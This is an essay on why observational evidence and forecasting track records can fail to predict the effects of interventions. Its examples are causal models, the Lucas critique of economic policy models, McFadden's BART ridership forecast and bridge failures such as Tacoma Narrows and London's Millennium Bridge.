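Hydrologists may have to predict what groundwater will do if left alone, but people often want predictions about a system they intend to change, by pumping out the water, building a railway or altering a tax. Their evidence is usually intervention-free, meaning that it comes from watching the system without manipulating it. This problem is hardest for those who judge models by their past predictions, because a model can predict an undisturbed system very well and still be wrong about what happens when someone disturbs it.

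### Two models that fit the same observations

Suppose again that scuffed softballs tend to land faster than smooth ones. Let $X$ measure how scuffed a ball is and $Y$ its speed when it lands. Both are standardised (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and have bell-shaped distributions. Their correlation is 0.5.

In model A, scuffs change the airflow and make the ball faster:

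$$Y = 0.5X + e$$

Here $e$ stands for everything else that affects the speed and is unrelated to $X$. In model B, scuffs make no difference. Rain both scuffs the balls and makes them heavier, but nobody recorded the time each ball spent outside, $Z$:

$$X = \sqrt{0.5}\,Z + e_1, \qquad Y = \sqrt{0.5}\,Z + e_2$$

Multiplying the two coefficients gives a correlation of 0.5, the same as in model A. Under either model, a ball with an $X$ of 2 has an expected $Y$ of 1. Observing a million more balls would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not favour either model.

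Now suppose someone sands a ball until its $X$ is 2. Such an intervention removes the influence of a variable's usual causes (*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, 2026). The expected $Y$ is still 1 in model A, but in model B it is 0, because a sanded ball is no more likely than any other to have been out in the rain.

Mixtures of the two models fit just as well. For example, scuffs might slow the ball, with a direct effect of −0.2, while time in the rain contributes 0.7 to the correlation. Sanding a ball to an $X$ of 2 would then lower its expected $Y$ to −0.4. So we can't even tell from the observations whether sanding makes a ball faster or slower.

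This difficulty is separate from Hume's. Even a guarantee that scuffs and speed will always have a correlation of 0.5 in balls that people leave alone would not help us choose between the two models, since that correlation holds in both.

The example is not unusual. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the facts about interventions determine the facts about observation, because observing a system amounts to an intervention that changes nothing. The reverse doesn't hold. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to answer every question about interventions.

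### What can break the tie

An engineer who knows something about the mechanism can estimate the effect from observations alone. Suppose scuffs can affect a ball's speed only by changing its drag, and she measures the drag of each ball. She finds that one more unit of scuffing goes with 0.4 units less drag, and that among equally scuffed balls, one unit less drag goes with 0.5 units more speed. Each unit of scuffing then adds $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ units of speed, and the other 0.3 of the correlation must come from a common cause such as rain. This calculation relies on Pearl's front-door criterion, which requires that all of the effect pass through drag and that no hidden factor influence both drag and either scuffing or speed. If rain also changes the drag by swelling the leather, the calculation is wrong.

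Sometimes an outside event changes $X$ for reasons unrelated to the hidden causes, which is called a natural experiment. The physician John Snow used one in London in 1854 to investigate whether dirty water spread cholera. Two companies supplied water to many of the same streets, but only one had moved its intake upriver, away from the city's sewage. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, there were 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among the other's. Poverty or bad air could hardly explain the difference, because neighbours on the same street often had different suppliers.

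Snow still had to assume that the two companies' customers were otherwise alike, and that the choice of company affected cholera only through the water. Both assumptions were reasonable, and he could partly check them by comparing the households. Researchers have to make similar assumptions about every natural experiment, including the volcanic eruptions that climate scientists use.

A third method is to look for relationships that stay the same when conditions change. Suppose some of the softballs come from a gravel pitch, which scuffs them independently of rain and doubles the variance of $X$. In model A, the slope of the line that predicts $Y$ from $X$ is still 0.5. In model B it falls to 0.25, because the added scuffing has no connection to speed.

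*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers test whether each set of predictors, including the empty set, predicts $Y$ with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every environment. They then keep only the variables that appear in all the sets that pass. In model A, the empty set fails because speeds vary more among the balls from the gravel pitch, so the procedure identifies scuffing as a cause. In model B, the empty set passes because the gravel doesn't affect speeds, so the procedure identifies no cause. At the usual setting, the chance of wrongly identifying any variable as a cause is at most 5%.

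That guarantee depends on $Y$ responding to its causes in the same way in every environment and, in the basic version, on no hidden factor influencing both $Y$ and its causes. The environments also have to differ enough. If all the pitches are alike, the empty set passes in both models and the researchers learn nothing, though the procedure doesn't mislead them.

Peters and colleagues write that a causal model's predictions will generally work as well under interventions as in ordinary observation. This is true as long as the intervention doesn't change how $Y$ responds to its causes. Unlike a softball that someone plans to sand, people can find out about a new policy, and they may respond by changing the relationships that the model relies on.

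### Lucas's argument about economic policy

In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models to compare policies. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described their general form:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ includes the government's policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of parameters that economists calibrated on past data. To evaluate a policy, they changed $x_t$ and kept $\theta$ fixed. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore $\theta$.

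One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which employment and output tend to be high when inflation is high. Lucas supposed that sellers who see the price of their product rise can't immediately tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

$$\text{output above trend} = k \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

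Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above trend. A line fitted to these data would show a stable relationship, but permanent inflation of 4% would not keep output 1% higher, because the gain would disappear once people expected 4%. $k$ would also fall if inflation became more erratic, because sellers would learn that a price rise is a poor sign of demand for their own product and would respond to it less.

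Lucas's other main example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected any change in the credit to be permanent. In Lucas's model, the amount of capital that firms want to add when the credit comes into force is proportional to

$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)$$

where $r$ is the annual cost of capital and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out. The chance that a credit in force will continue next year is $p$, and the chance that one will be introduced next year if there is none now is $q$. Lucas used 0.14 for $r$ and 0.15 for $\delta$. If the credit arrives unexpectedly and firms think it will last forever, $q$ is 0 and $p$ is 1, which gives 0.29. If the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, $q$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0, which gives 1.31. The temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect, because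 firms hurry to buy equipment before it ends.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. He thought they did so partly because forecasters adjusted their equations as new data arrived, and that this success was no evidence that the models could compare policies. This is a strong objection to relying on a forecasting record alone, since it explains why a record under one policy may not carry over to another.

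Lucas thought economists might still be able to predict how people will respond to a policy if the government announces it as a rule and people understand it. This requires a model of people's aims and options, because a new policy is less likely to change these than to change people's habits. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies.

### What later tests found

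Lucas's argument shows that parameters can change when policy does, but not by how much. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the articles citing Lucas and found virtually no evidence that the problem mattered in real data. Their own study of UK money demand also found evidence against it.

In October 1979, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, the US Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, used this change to compare a model in which inflation and output depend on their own past values with models of the kind Lucas had recommended, in which people look ahead. When they split the data at the known dates of policy changes, the backward-looking model's parameters showed no significant shift. The forward-looking models fitted the data worse, and their parameters did shift. When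 they let the test search for the date of a break, however, even the backward-looking model showed some instability. They also warned that a model that stayed stable through past policy changes may not stay stable through new ones.

Weak tests may be part of the explanation. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied a standard test to data from a simulated economy and found that in small samples it couldn't detect the effect Lucas described. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* argues that past changes in US monetary policy were too small to shift the parameters of backward-looking models much. Lubik and Surico, in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that the effect matters once the test allows for changes in the size of the random shocks.

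A policy change may also alter one relationship and leave another largely unchanged. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the 1979 policy change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but substantially affected the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. The effect on interest rates makes sense because long-term rates depend heavily on what lenders expect short-term rates to be.

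The critique therefore seems right in principle, but it matters more in some cases than in others. An economist can reasonably use an old relationship to predict the result of a small policy change, but the tests give little support for doing so when the change is larger than any in the data.

Recent work tries to get around the problem by using more evidence and less theory. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) study a broad family of economic models in which effects are proportional to their causes. They show that in these models, economists can calculate what would happen under a different policy rule if they know the effects of surprise departures from the present rule, including announcements about future policy. The calculation combines these surprises to imitate the new rule. But economists need estimates of the effects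 of many such announcements, and the data cover only some of them. Wolf describes the remaining role of a theoretical model as extrapolating to the rest.

### Predicting ridership on a railway before it opened

The economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict the effect of opening the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) around San Francisco. Planners at the time mostly used "gravity models", which estimate the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden thought these were too coarse to predict how people would respond to a new kind of transport, so he modelled the choices of individual commuters instead.

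The model gives each way of getting to work a score $V$, which combines its cost, travel time, waiting time and so on with facts about the commuter. The probability that the commuter chooses option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

McFadden's colleague Kenneth Train describes one version in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977). The researchers calibrated it on 771 workers surveyed before BART was available, who could drive alone, share a car, or take a bus reached on foot or by car. A minute of walking lowered an option's score by 0.069 and a minute riding on public transport lowered it by 0.026, so commuters disliked walking about 2.7 times as much as riding. To add BART, the researchers calculated its scores from its own travel times and costs and otherwise treated it like a bus. The formula makes this easy because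 the ratio between the probabilities of any two options doesn't depend on what else is available, so in the model a commuter who was three times as likely to drive as to take the bus stays three times as likely after BART opens.

In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), McFadden recalls that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of trips to work, while his team predicted 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), before the trains began running he had projected about half of BART's own figure. Official forecasts for railways were often too high. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study in which Don Pickrell found that ridership forecasts for ten federally funded US rail projects were far too high on average.

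But the match between 6.3% and 6.2% is less impressive given that both numbers are the same as those Train obtained after removing the option of walking to a BART station and the four people in the sample who had chosen it. With that option included, the model predicted nearly twice BART's actual share.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
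|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden concedes that the team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, and 0.6% did. It also predicted too few people driving to the stations, which offset part of the error in BART's total. The version without walking predicted too few commuters in their own cars and too many on buses, but its forecast of BART's share was almost exactly right. That match was partly luck, because the sample had only about 630 people and chance alone could easily have moved BART's measured share by a percentage point.

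Train considered several possible causes of the error. The rule about fixed ratios might have been wrong, since a new rail line might take more riders from buses than from cars. But two models without that rule still overpredicted the use of public transport, by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original. The data were also flawed. The researchers had derived walking times from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus routes, so the walks to bus stops in their data were too short. That could explain why the model predicted too many bus passengers, but not why it predicted too many people walking to BART, because planners knew where the stations would be. Train tentatively concluded that walking to BART had some important feature that the model left out because no earlier option shared it.

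The model overestimated how many people would walk, whereas a hidden common cause, as in model B, could have made it underestimate them. People who dislike buses may choose homes far from bus stops, which would make long walks look more off-putting than they are. People's preferences also seem to have been fairly stable. Train found no significant difference between how commuters valued walking, waiting and riding time for BART and for buses. The false assumption was that BART differed from buses only in the values of the model's variables, and nobody could have tested this on commuters who had never had a BART station to walk to.

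### Sciences that cannot intervene

Astronomers can't move a galaxy to see what happens. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that the best reason to believe in things nobody can see, such as electrons, is that physicists can use them as tools to affect something else. In *Extragalactic Reality* (1989), he accepted that this reason doesn't apply to objects outside our galaxy and argued for antirealism about astrophysics. Antirealists hold that a theory can be useful for describing observations without giving good reason to believe in the unseen things it mentions. Allzén notes in *Extragalactic Reality Revisited* that few defenders of realism have discussed astrophysics.

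Hacking's main case was gravitational lensing, in which a massive object bends the light from something behind it and can produce two images of one source. Critics have replied that neither his philosophical views nor the facts about lensing lead to antirealism. Lensing also allows a good test without intervention. The light in the two images travels by paths of different lengths, so any change in the source should appear in one image first and in the other later. In December 1994, one image of the quasar that Hacking had discussed suddenly dimmed. Astronomers predicted that the other would do the same, and it did about 14 months after the first. Two separate quasars would not be expected to change in the same way. The test reveals less about how the lens's mass is distributed, since several distributions can produce the same images.

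Hacking asked whether people should believe that certain things exist, not whether they can predict what those things will do. Astronomers mostly predict the behavior of objects that nobody will disturb, so the difference between model A and model B doesn't matter for these predictions. They can also rely on physics that others have tested by experiment on Earth.

Having only observations does matter when someone plans an intervention. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, to test whether people could deflect an asteroid that threatened the Earth. Astronomers already knew how long Dimorphos took to orbit, but they couldn't predict precisely how much the collision would shorten that time, because it depended on how much rubble the impact threw off. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success, and the collision shortened the orbit by about 32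 minutes.

### Assumptions that stay untested

According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, a theorem about causal models implies that assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions from observation alone can't be verified statistically, even in principle. Researchers can still test some consequences of these assumptions and replace a doubtful assumption with a safer one. Snow, for example, came to assume that neighbours with different water suppliers were otherwise alike, which was much safer than assuming that only water distinguished London's healthy districts from its sick ones. But he still had to assume that no hidden difference between the neighbours affected who fell ill.

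Predicting the result of an intervention also requires assuming that it will change only what its planners intend. In Pearl's notation, $do(x)$ changes $X$ and leaves every other mechanism alone, but real interventions usually change other things too. Sanding a softball to make it smoother also makes it lighter, and building a railway leads to car parks around its stations.

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden common causes because researchers assign the treatment at random. But they don't show that people will respond the same way to a larger or longer intervention. A trial that gave 500 firms a tax credit for a year would measure how those firms responded to a temporary credit. If the government then gave every firm a permanent credit, firms would have no reason to rush their purchases, and their combined orders might push up the price of equipment. Nobody can observe that response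 before the policy begins, so economists have to predict it from what they know about why firms invest.

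## Bridges: can tests reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out?

Engineers can usually predict how a bridge will behave before it is built, partly because a steel beam, unlike a firm, has no expectations that a new plan could change. In the most famous of their rare failures, the calculations were correct for what they covered but left out a way the bridge could move.

### Why most bridges stand up

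Suppose each beam of a new footbridge spans 20 m and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre, roughly the weight of a tonne on every metre. Statics, the study of forces on things at rest, gives the bending moment at the middle of the beam, which measures the bending effect of the load:

$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{10 \times 20^2}{8} = 500 \text{ kN m}$$

Dividing this by the section modulus $S$, which depends only on the shape and size of the beam's cross-section, gives the greatest stress in the steel. If $S$ is 0.003 cubic metres, then

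$$\sigma = \frac{M}{S} = \frac{500}{0.003} \approx 167{,}000 \text{ kN/m}^2 = 167 \text{ MPa}$$

Laboratory tests show that a common structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 355 megapascals (MPa), so the steel in this beam would be under less than half that stress. Engineers can also use the formula to identify a design that is too weak. With the same beam and the same load per metre, a 40 m span would have four times the bending moment and a stress of 667 MPa, which the steel couldn't bear.

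The safety factor is 355 divided by 167, or about 2.1. It allows for a poor batch of steel, a heavier crowd than expected or a small calculation error. Engineers can also park loaded lorries on a finished bridge to check that it sags as predicted, and they use scale models where the behaviour is hard to calculate.

A safety factor protects against larger loads of the kinds engineers have considered, but it may not protect against a different kind of behaviour. The beam formula describes a beam at rest, so it can't show whether a small movement would die away or grow. Stronger steel doesn't help prevent growing movement, because it is no stiffer than ordinary steel. If engineers use the extra strength to make the beam thinner, the bridge will move more.

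*Failed Bridges* (Happy Pontist, 2010) quotes the engineer Joachim Scheer, who found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". He thought bridges fail because engineers never considered some possibility, or because of gross rashness. Detailed calculation may still be important, since a survey of failures leaves out every bridge it saved.

### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, a suspension bridge with a main span of 853 m, opened in July 1940. It collapsed that November in a wind of 42 miles per hour, as the engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004). Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading expert on the theory of suspension bridges.

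That theory gave him a good reason to make the deck slender. The cables of a suspension bridge are already under great tension from the weight of the deck, and this tension resists any change in their shape. Suppose uneven traffic bends the deck into waves of length $\lambda$. Leaving out some details, the load per metre needed to produce each metre of deflection is

$$H\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\right)^2 + EI\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\right)^4$$

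Here $H$ is the horizontal pull of the cables and $EI$ is the bending stiffness of the deck. Doubling the wavelength divides the cables' contribution by 4 and the deck's by 16. So on a long span, the cables provide most of the resistance, and a stiff deck adds little. In 1933 Moisseiff and Frederick Lienhard extended this reasoning to a steady wind from the side. As the wind pushes the deck sideways, the hanging cables pull it back, much as gravity pulls back a pendulum.

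Tacoma's designers took this idea unusually far. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* compares the bridge with the George Washington Bridge in New York. Tacoma's span was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the New York bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 in New York. Investigators still concluded that the design followed the accepted practice of the day.

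Accounts of the bridge usually say that its engineers designed it to withstand steady winds of about 120 miles per hour. The pressure of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so the wind that destroyed the bridge pushed on it only about an eighth as hard as the design wind would have. By the static calculation, the bridge had a large margin of safety.

The wind destroyed it by twisting it. When the deck twisted slightly, the air flowing past its solid side girders formed swirls of low pressure that twisted it further, according to Practical Engineering's *Why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapsed*. The deck then sprang back, overshot, and the same thing happened in the other direction. Engineers call this flutter. A simplified equation for the angle of twist $\theta$ is

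$$J\ddot\theta + \big(c - a(U)\big)\dot\theta + K\theta = 0$$

$J$ is the deck's inertia and $K$ its resistance to twisting. The damping $c$ is the bridge's tendency to lose energy as it moves, and $a(U)$ is the effect of the air at wind speed $U$. In a light wind, $a(U)$ is smaller than $c$, and any twist dies away. Above a critical speed, $a(U)$ is larger than $c$, and each twist is bigger than the last. If $a(U)$ exceeded $c$ by 1% of critical damping (the least damping that would stop the deck from swinging), each cycle would be about 6.5% larger than the one before. At Tacoma's rate of about 12 cycles a minute, the motion would double in a minute.

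A static calculation sets $\dot\theta$ and $\ddot\theta$ to zero, so the term for the effect that destroyed the bridge drops out. Changing the values for the wind load or the steel's strength would not have restored it.

For its first four months the deck had mostly bounced up and down, which earned it the nickname "Galloping Gertie". On the day of the collapse, a cable slipped at the middle of the span and separated into two unequal lengths. According to Live Science's *Science history*, this allowed the deck to start twisting.

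### Why it was not resonance

Generations of physics students were taught that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed through resonance, in which an outside force pushes in time with a structure's natural frequency, like a parent pushing a swing. One textbook, quoted in Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, described a fluctuating wind force "in resonance with a natural frequency of the structure". The usual explanation for this force is that vortices peel off an object at regular intervals in a steady wind.

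In a 42 mph wind, a motionless deck with girders as deep as Tacoma's would shed vortices about once a second, but the bridge twisted only once every five seconds, so the two rhythms don't match as resonance requires. Resonance should also weaken once the wind passes the speed at which the vortices match the bridge's twisting, but the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan explained in 1991 that the twisting effect at Tacoma kept growing with wind speed.

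Resonance does seem to explain the earlier bouncing. STRUCTURE magazine attributes those movements to vortices that formed at the bridge's natural frequencies, and notes that such vibrations limit their own growth. Months of bouncing without serious damage were therefore poor evidence that the bridge could survive twisting.

The collapse was a full-scale test that showed the theory was missing something, but engineers needed many more experiments to work out what it was. A federal board that included Othmar Ammann, the designer of the George Washington Bridge, and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán investigated for months. According to WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the board attributed the failure to the "random action of turbulent wind" in general.

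### What a scale model can show

F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington had already begun some of those experiments, testing models of the bridge after it started to bounce. A few days before the collapse, he proposed cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved panels to smooth the flow of air.

A physical model has an important advantage over an equation. Air acts on it in every way that air can, including ways that nobody has thought of, whereas a computer program includes only the effects that someone has put into it. But the model has to reproduce the right conditions. For flutter, the most important is that the ratio

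$$\frac{U}{fB}$$

should be the same for the model as for the bridge, where $f$ is the frequency of the twisting and $B$ the width of the deck. A model at one hundredth of full size might twist ten times as fast in a wind one tenth as strong, which keeps the ratio unchanged.

Other ratios do change, including the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times size and helps determine when a flow becomes turbulent. It would be a thousand times smaller for this model than for the bridge. This usually matters little for a deck with sharp edges, because the air separates from the edges at either scale. It can matter a good deal for rounded shapes, for the same reason that a softball may have a drag crisis. So a scale model can reveal a mechanism that its makers overlooked, but only if the mechanism still operates at the smaller scale and the test includes the conditions that trigger it.

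### The Millennium Bridge

People walking across London's Millennium Bridge made it sway, a fault that a wind tunnel could not have exposed. The shallow suspension footbridge opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at once. It swayed sideways by as much as 7 cm, according to ENR's *New explanation given for London's wobbling Millennium Bridge after two decades*. Some people had to hold on to the balustrades, and the bridge closed two days later.

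The bridge's vertical movements were as predicted. The problem was that its designers, like other footbridge designers, had assumed that walkers load a bridge only vertically, as Petroski points out in AISC (2006). Each step also pushes slightly to the left or right. This sideways force is only about a tenth of the vertical one, and engineers expected the pushes to cancel out when a crowd walks out of step.

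In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, describe how they investigated. They had people walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, then sent groups across the bridge itself, starting with 100 people in July 2000. From the bridge's movements they calculated that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed:

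$$F = kV$$

Ordinary damping opposes motion, but this force acts in the same direction as the motion, so each walker cancels some of the bridge's damping. Arup's formula for the number of walkers that cancels all of it, as given by Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, is

$$N_L = \frac{4\pi c f M}{\mu k}$$

The numerator is the bridge's own damping, which depends on the damping ratio $c$ (a fraction of critical damping), the frequency $f$ of the sideways vibration and the mass $M$ that takes part in it. The denominator is the average damping that one walker removes. The tests suggested a $k$ of about 300 newton-seconds per metre. The factor $\mu$, typically 0.5, accounts for some parts of the deck moving less than others.

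An imaginary footbridge with $c = 0.005$, $f = 0.8$ cycles per second and $M = 150{,}000$ kg has a limit of about 50 walkers. Any sway dies away with fewer walkers, but with more, a small disturbance can grow until people can no longer walk normally.

A bridge like this could carry 45 people every day for years without trouble and then sway alarmingly under 55. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warn that good performance under smaller crowds "is not a guide to its future performance" once the number reaches the critical value. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a record of success, because the bridge could have a perfect record until a crowd of that size crossed it.

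But measurements of a different quantity, the damping, would have given a warning. On the imaginary bridge, the sway from a sideways push on the empty deck takes about 40 seconds to fade to roughly a third of its original size. With 25 people walking, the damping is halved and the sway takes 80 seconds to fade by that much. With 40 people, it takes 200 seconds. An engineer who plotted the damping against the number of walkers could extend a straight line through the results and see it reach zero at 50 walkers, without putting 50 people on the bridge. However, she would need some reason to measure sideways damping while people were walking.

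### The right repair and a doubtful explanation

Arup fitted 37 fluid dampers, along with devices to reduce vertical vibration. Its engineers allowed for two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 at the peak on opening day. The bridge reopened in February 2002, and the repair worked.

Arup's explanation was that a chance sway made it more comfortable for people to walk in time with the bridge, and that their matching steps then increased the sway. Popular accounts made this a famous example of spontaneous synchronisation. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that this explanation confuses cause and effect. In their view, the crowd starts the sway without walking in step, and if people match their steps at all, they do so later.

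They imagine two people who put a foot down at the same moment, one leaning to the left and the other to the right, so that their sideways pushes cancel. If the bridge now moves left, one person's leg becomes more upright and the other's more slanted. The more slanted leg pushes sideways harder than before and the more upright one less hard, so the net push is in the direction the bridge is already moving. A crowd walking at random can therefore still add energy to the sway.

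Belykh and colleagues tested the idea with three mathematical models of walkers. In the simplest, people never change the timing of their steps, so they can't synchronise, yet the bridge becomes unstable once there are enough of them. In a model where people synchronise readily, the bridge becomes unstable before they synchronise. Observations of real bridges also support the idea. When crowds made Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge sway in 2003, it vibrated at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. Analysts of video footage from a Japanese footbridge estimated that no more than 20% of the pedestrians were synchronised.

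This is a strong case against synchronisation as the trigger, though some details are uncertain. In the simulations, walkers at certain combinations of frequencies steady the bridge instead of disturbing it. The result also depends on how people keep their balance on a moving surface, and there are few experiments on that. The earlier paper *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* also modelled the sway as a result of balancing and noted the lack of evidence for synchronised steps when the sway begins.

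The repair succeeded even though part of the explanation was probably wrong. Arup had measured the force from real walkers on the same bridge, at the frequencies that mattered, so the engineers needed only the measured relationship. A defender of track records could fairly claim this as a success. The explanation matters when engineers design a different bridge. If they think a crowd must fall into step, they may consider a bridge safe because its natural frequency is far from a normal walking rhythm. Belykh and colleagues call that strategy potentially dangerous. Low and Burnton set $k$ to zero above 1.3 cycles per second, reasoning that people rarely walk fast enough to match such frequencies, but Arup's tests on the bridge went no higher than 1.03.

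Engineers could also have learned of the problem earlier. A German footbridge had swayed under 300 to 400 people by 1972, and demonstrators set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975. Belykh and colleagues know of at least 30 such bridges. They include arches, suspension bridges and road bridges, so a designer who looked only at the history of shallow suspension footbridges would have missed most of the evidence. Arup's formula shows that the similarities that matter are in frequency, mass and damping.

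### Does a proven design fail every 30 years?

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker proposed that failures like Tacoma's follow a pattern. They studied 143 structural accidents and drew attention to a series of prominent bridge failures. Brady gives the main causes:

| Failure | Years since the last | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | – | Cast-iron beams buckled and twisted sideways |
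| Tay, 1879 | 32 | The design did not allow enough for wind |
| Quebec, 1907 | 28 | Parts under compression buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 33 | The deck moved dangerously in the wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | 30 | Thin steel plates buckled during construction |

Sibly and Walker thought that some factor is unimportant in the first bridges of a type, becomes important as engineers build them longer or lighter, and finally causes a collapse. By then, engineers have forgotten why the early designers were cautious. In the 1850s, for instance, John Roebling added stiffening trusses and extra cables to his suspension bridges because he knew that wind had destroyed others. The trusses and cables worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left them out.

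The Dee Bridge shows how a good record can encourage this. The government inspector disliked its design, but according to the historian James Sutherland, he virtually admitted that he approved it "because of the number of apparently successful ones already built".

The regular timing is much less convincing. Sibly and Walker themselves offered it as a point for discussion, not a serious observation. Five dates give only four intervals, and the two men chose the dates from a much longer list of accidents. They left out the suspension bridge at Angers in France, which collapsed under marching soldiers in 1850, three years after the Dee failure, and killed 226 of them. The Tay Bridge doesn't fit the explanation well either, because wind was a known load that its engineer underestimated. Petroski notes that the engineer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck the bridge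 the night it collapsed, and that none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built.

Petroski used the pattern to make a prediction, which tests it more fairly. In the early 1990s he suggested that a major failure was due around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. He then counted the Millennium Bridge and the Passerelle Solférino, a Paris footbridge that swayed in 1999, as the expected failures, although neither collapsed.

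Those footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation, because a force that designers had safely ignored became important. But they don't confirm the date, since the forecast was for a different kind of bridge and a much worse outcome. Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence, because if such collapses happened at random about once every 30 years, there would be an 18% chance of at least one within three years of 2000. Commentators also disagree about which failures count as the predicted one. Petroski excludes the Minneapolis bridge that collapsed in 2007, because the cause was undersized connecting plates, while Discover's *The man who predicted the bridge collapse* suggested that it might be the predicted failure, seven years late.

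The list also doesn't include the designs that engineers stretched successfully. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span, and it is still standing. Without knowing how many such designs survived, nobody can use the failures to estimate the risk of the next one. The explanation is still a good reason to check which assumptions a larger or lighter design might break, but there is little reason to expect a failure around 2030 in particular.

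### The Messina Strait Bridge

The planned bridge between Sicily and mainland Italy would go far beyond existing experience. According to *Мост на виражах*, a Russian newspaper report (Кухарчук, 2026), its main span would be 3,300 m, its deck 60.4 m wide and its towers 399 m high. The world's longest span today, on Turkey's 1915 Çanakkale Bridge, is 2,023 m.

Its designers have shaped the deck to prevent flutter. Two roadways and a railway would run on three separate box girders, and air passing through the gaps between them would reduce the difference in pressure above and below the deck. Several laboratories have tested scale models in wind tunnels, and the company responsible for the bridge reports that flutter would begin only in winds well above 200 km/h.

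The wind-tunnel evidence is much better than what Moisseiff had, because the air acts on a moving deck. But engineers still have to extrapolate. They usually measure the forces on a short length of deck, then calculate how the whole span would respond. This calculation is more delicate for very long bridges, because the cables provide nearly all the stiffness. That brings the natural frequencies of twisting and vertical motion closer together, making it easier for the wind to drive both at once. Analysts can include this effect because they know about it. The Çanakkale bridge, which also has a gap in its deck, provides some full-scale evidence, but only at about three fifths of the span.

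In August 2026, Italy's public works council unanimously allowed the Strait of Messina bridge to proceed to detailed design (il Giornale, *Ponte sullo Stretto, via libera unanime alla progettazione esecutiva*, 2026). The approval came with many conditions, and earthquakes were one of the council's main concerns (John, *Bridge over the Strait, 100 prescriptions and recommendations approved*, 2026). During the 2016 earthquake in central Italy, instruments recorded shaking that exceeded the bridge's design values, particularly those for the towers and anchor blocks, and the faults under the strait could produce a larger earthquake. The council's opinion partly confirmed warnings that experts from Italy's national geophysics institute had given two years earlier.

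This criticism resembles the problem at the Tay more than the one at Tacoma. The designers know that earthquakes shake towers, but they may have assumed too little shaking. Engineers can check this by recalculating with stronger ground motion, and they can strengthen the design if necessary.

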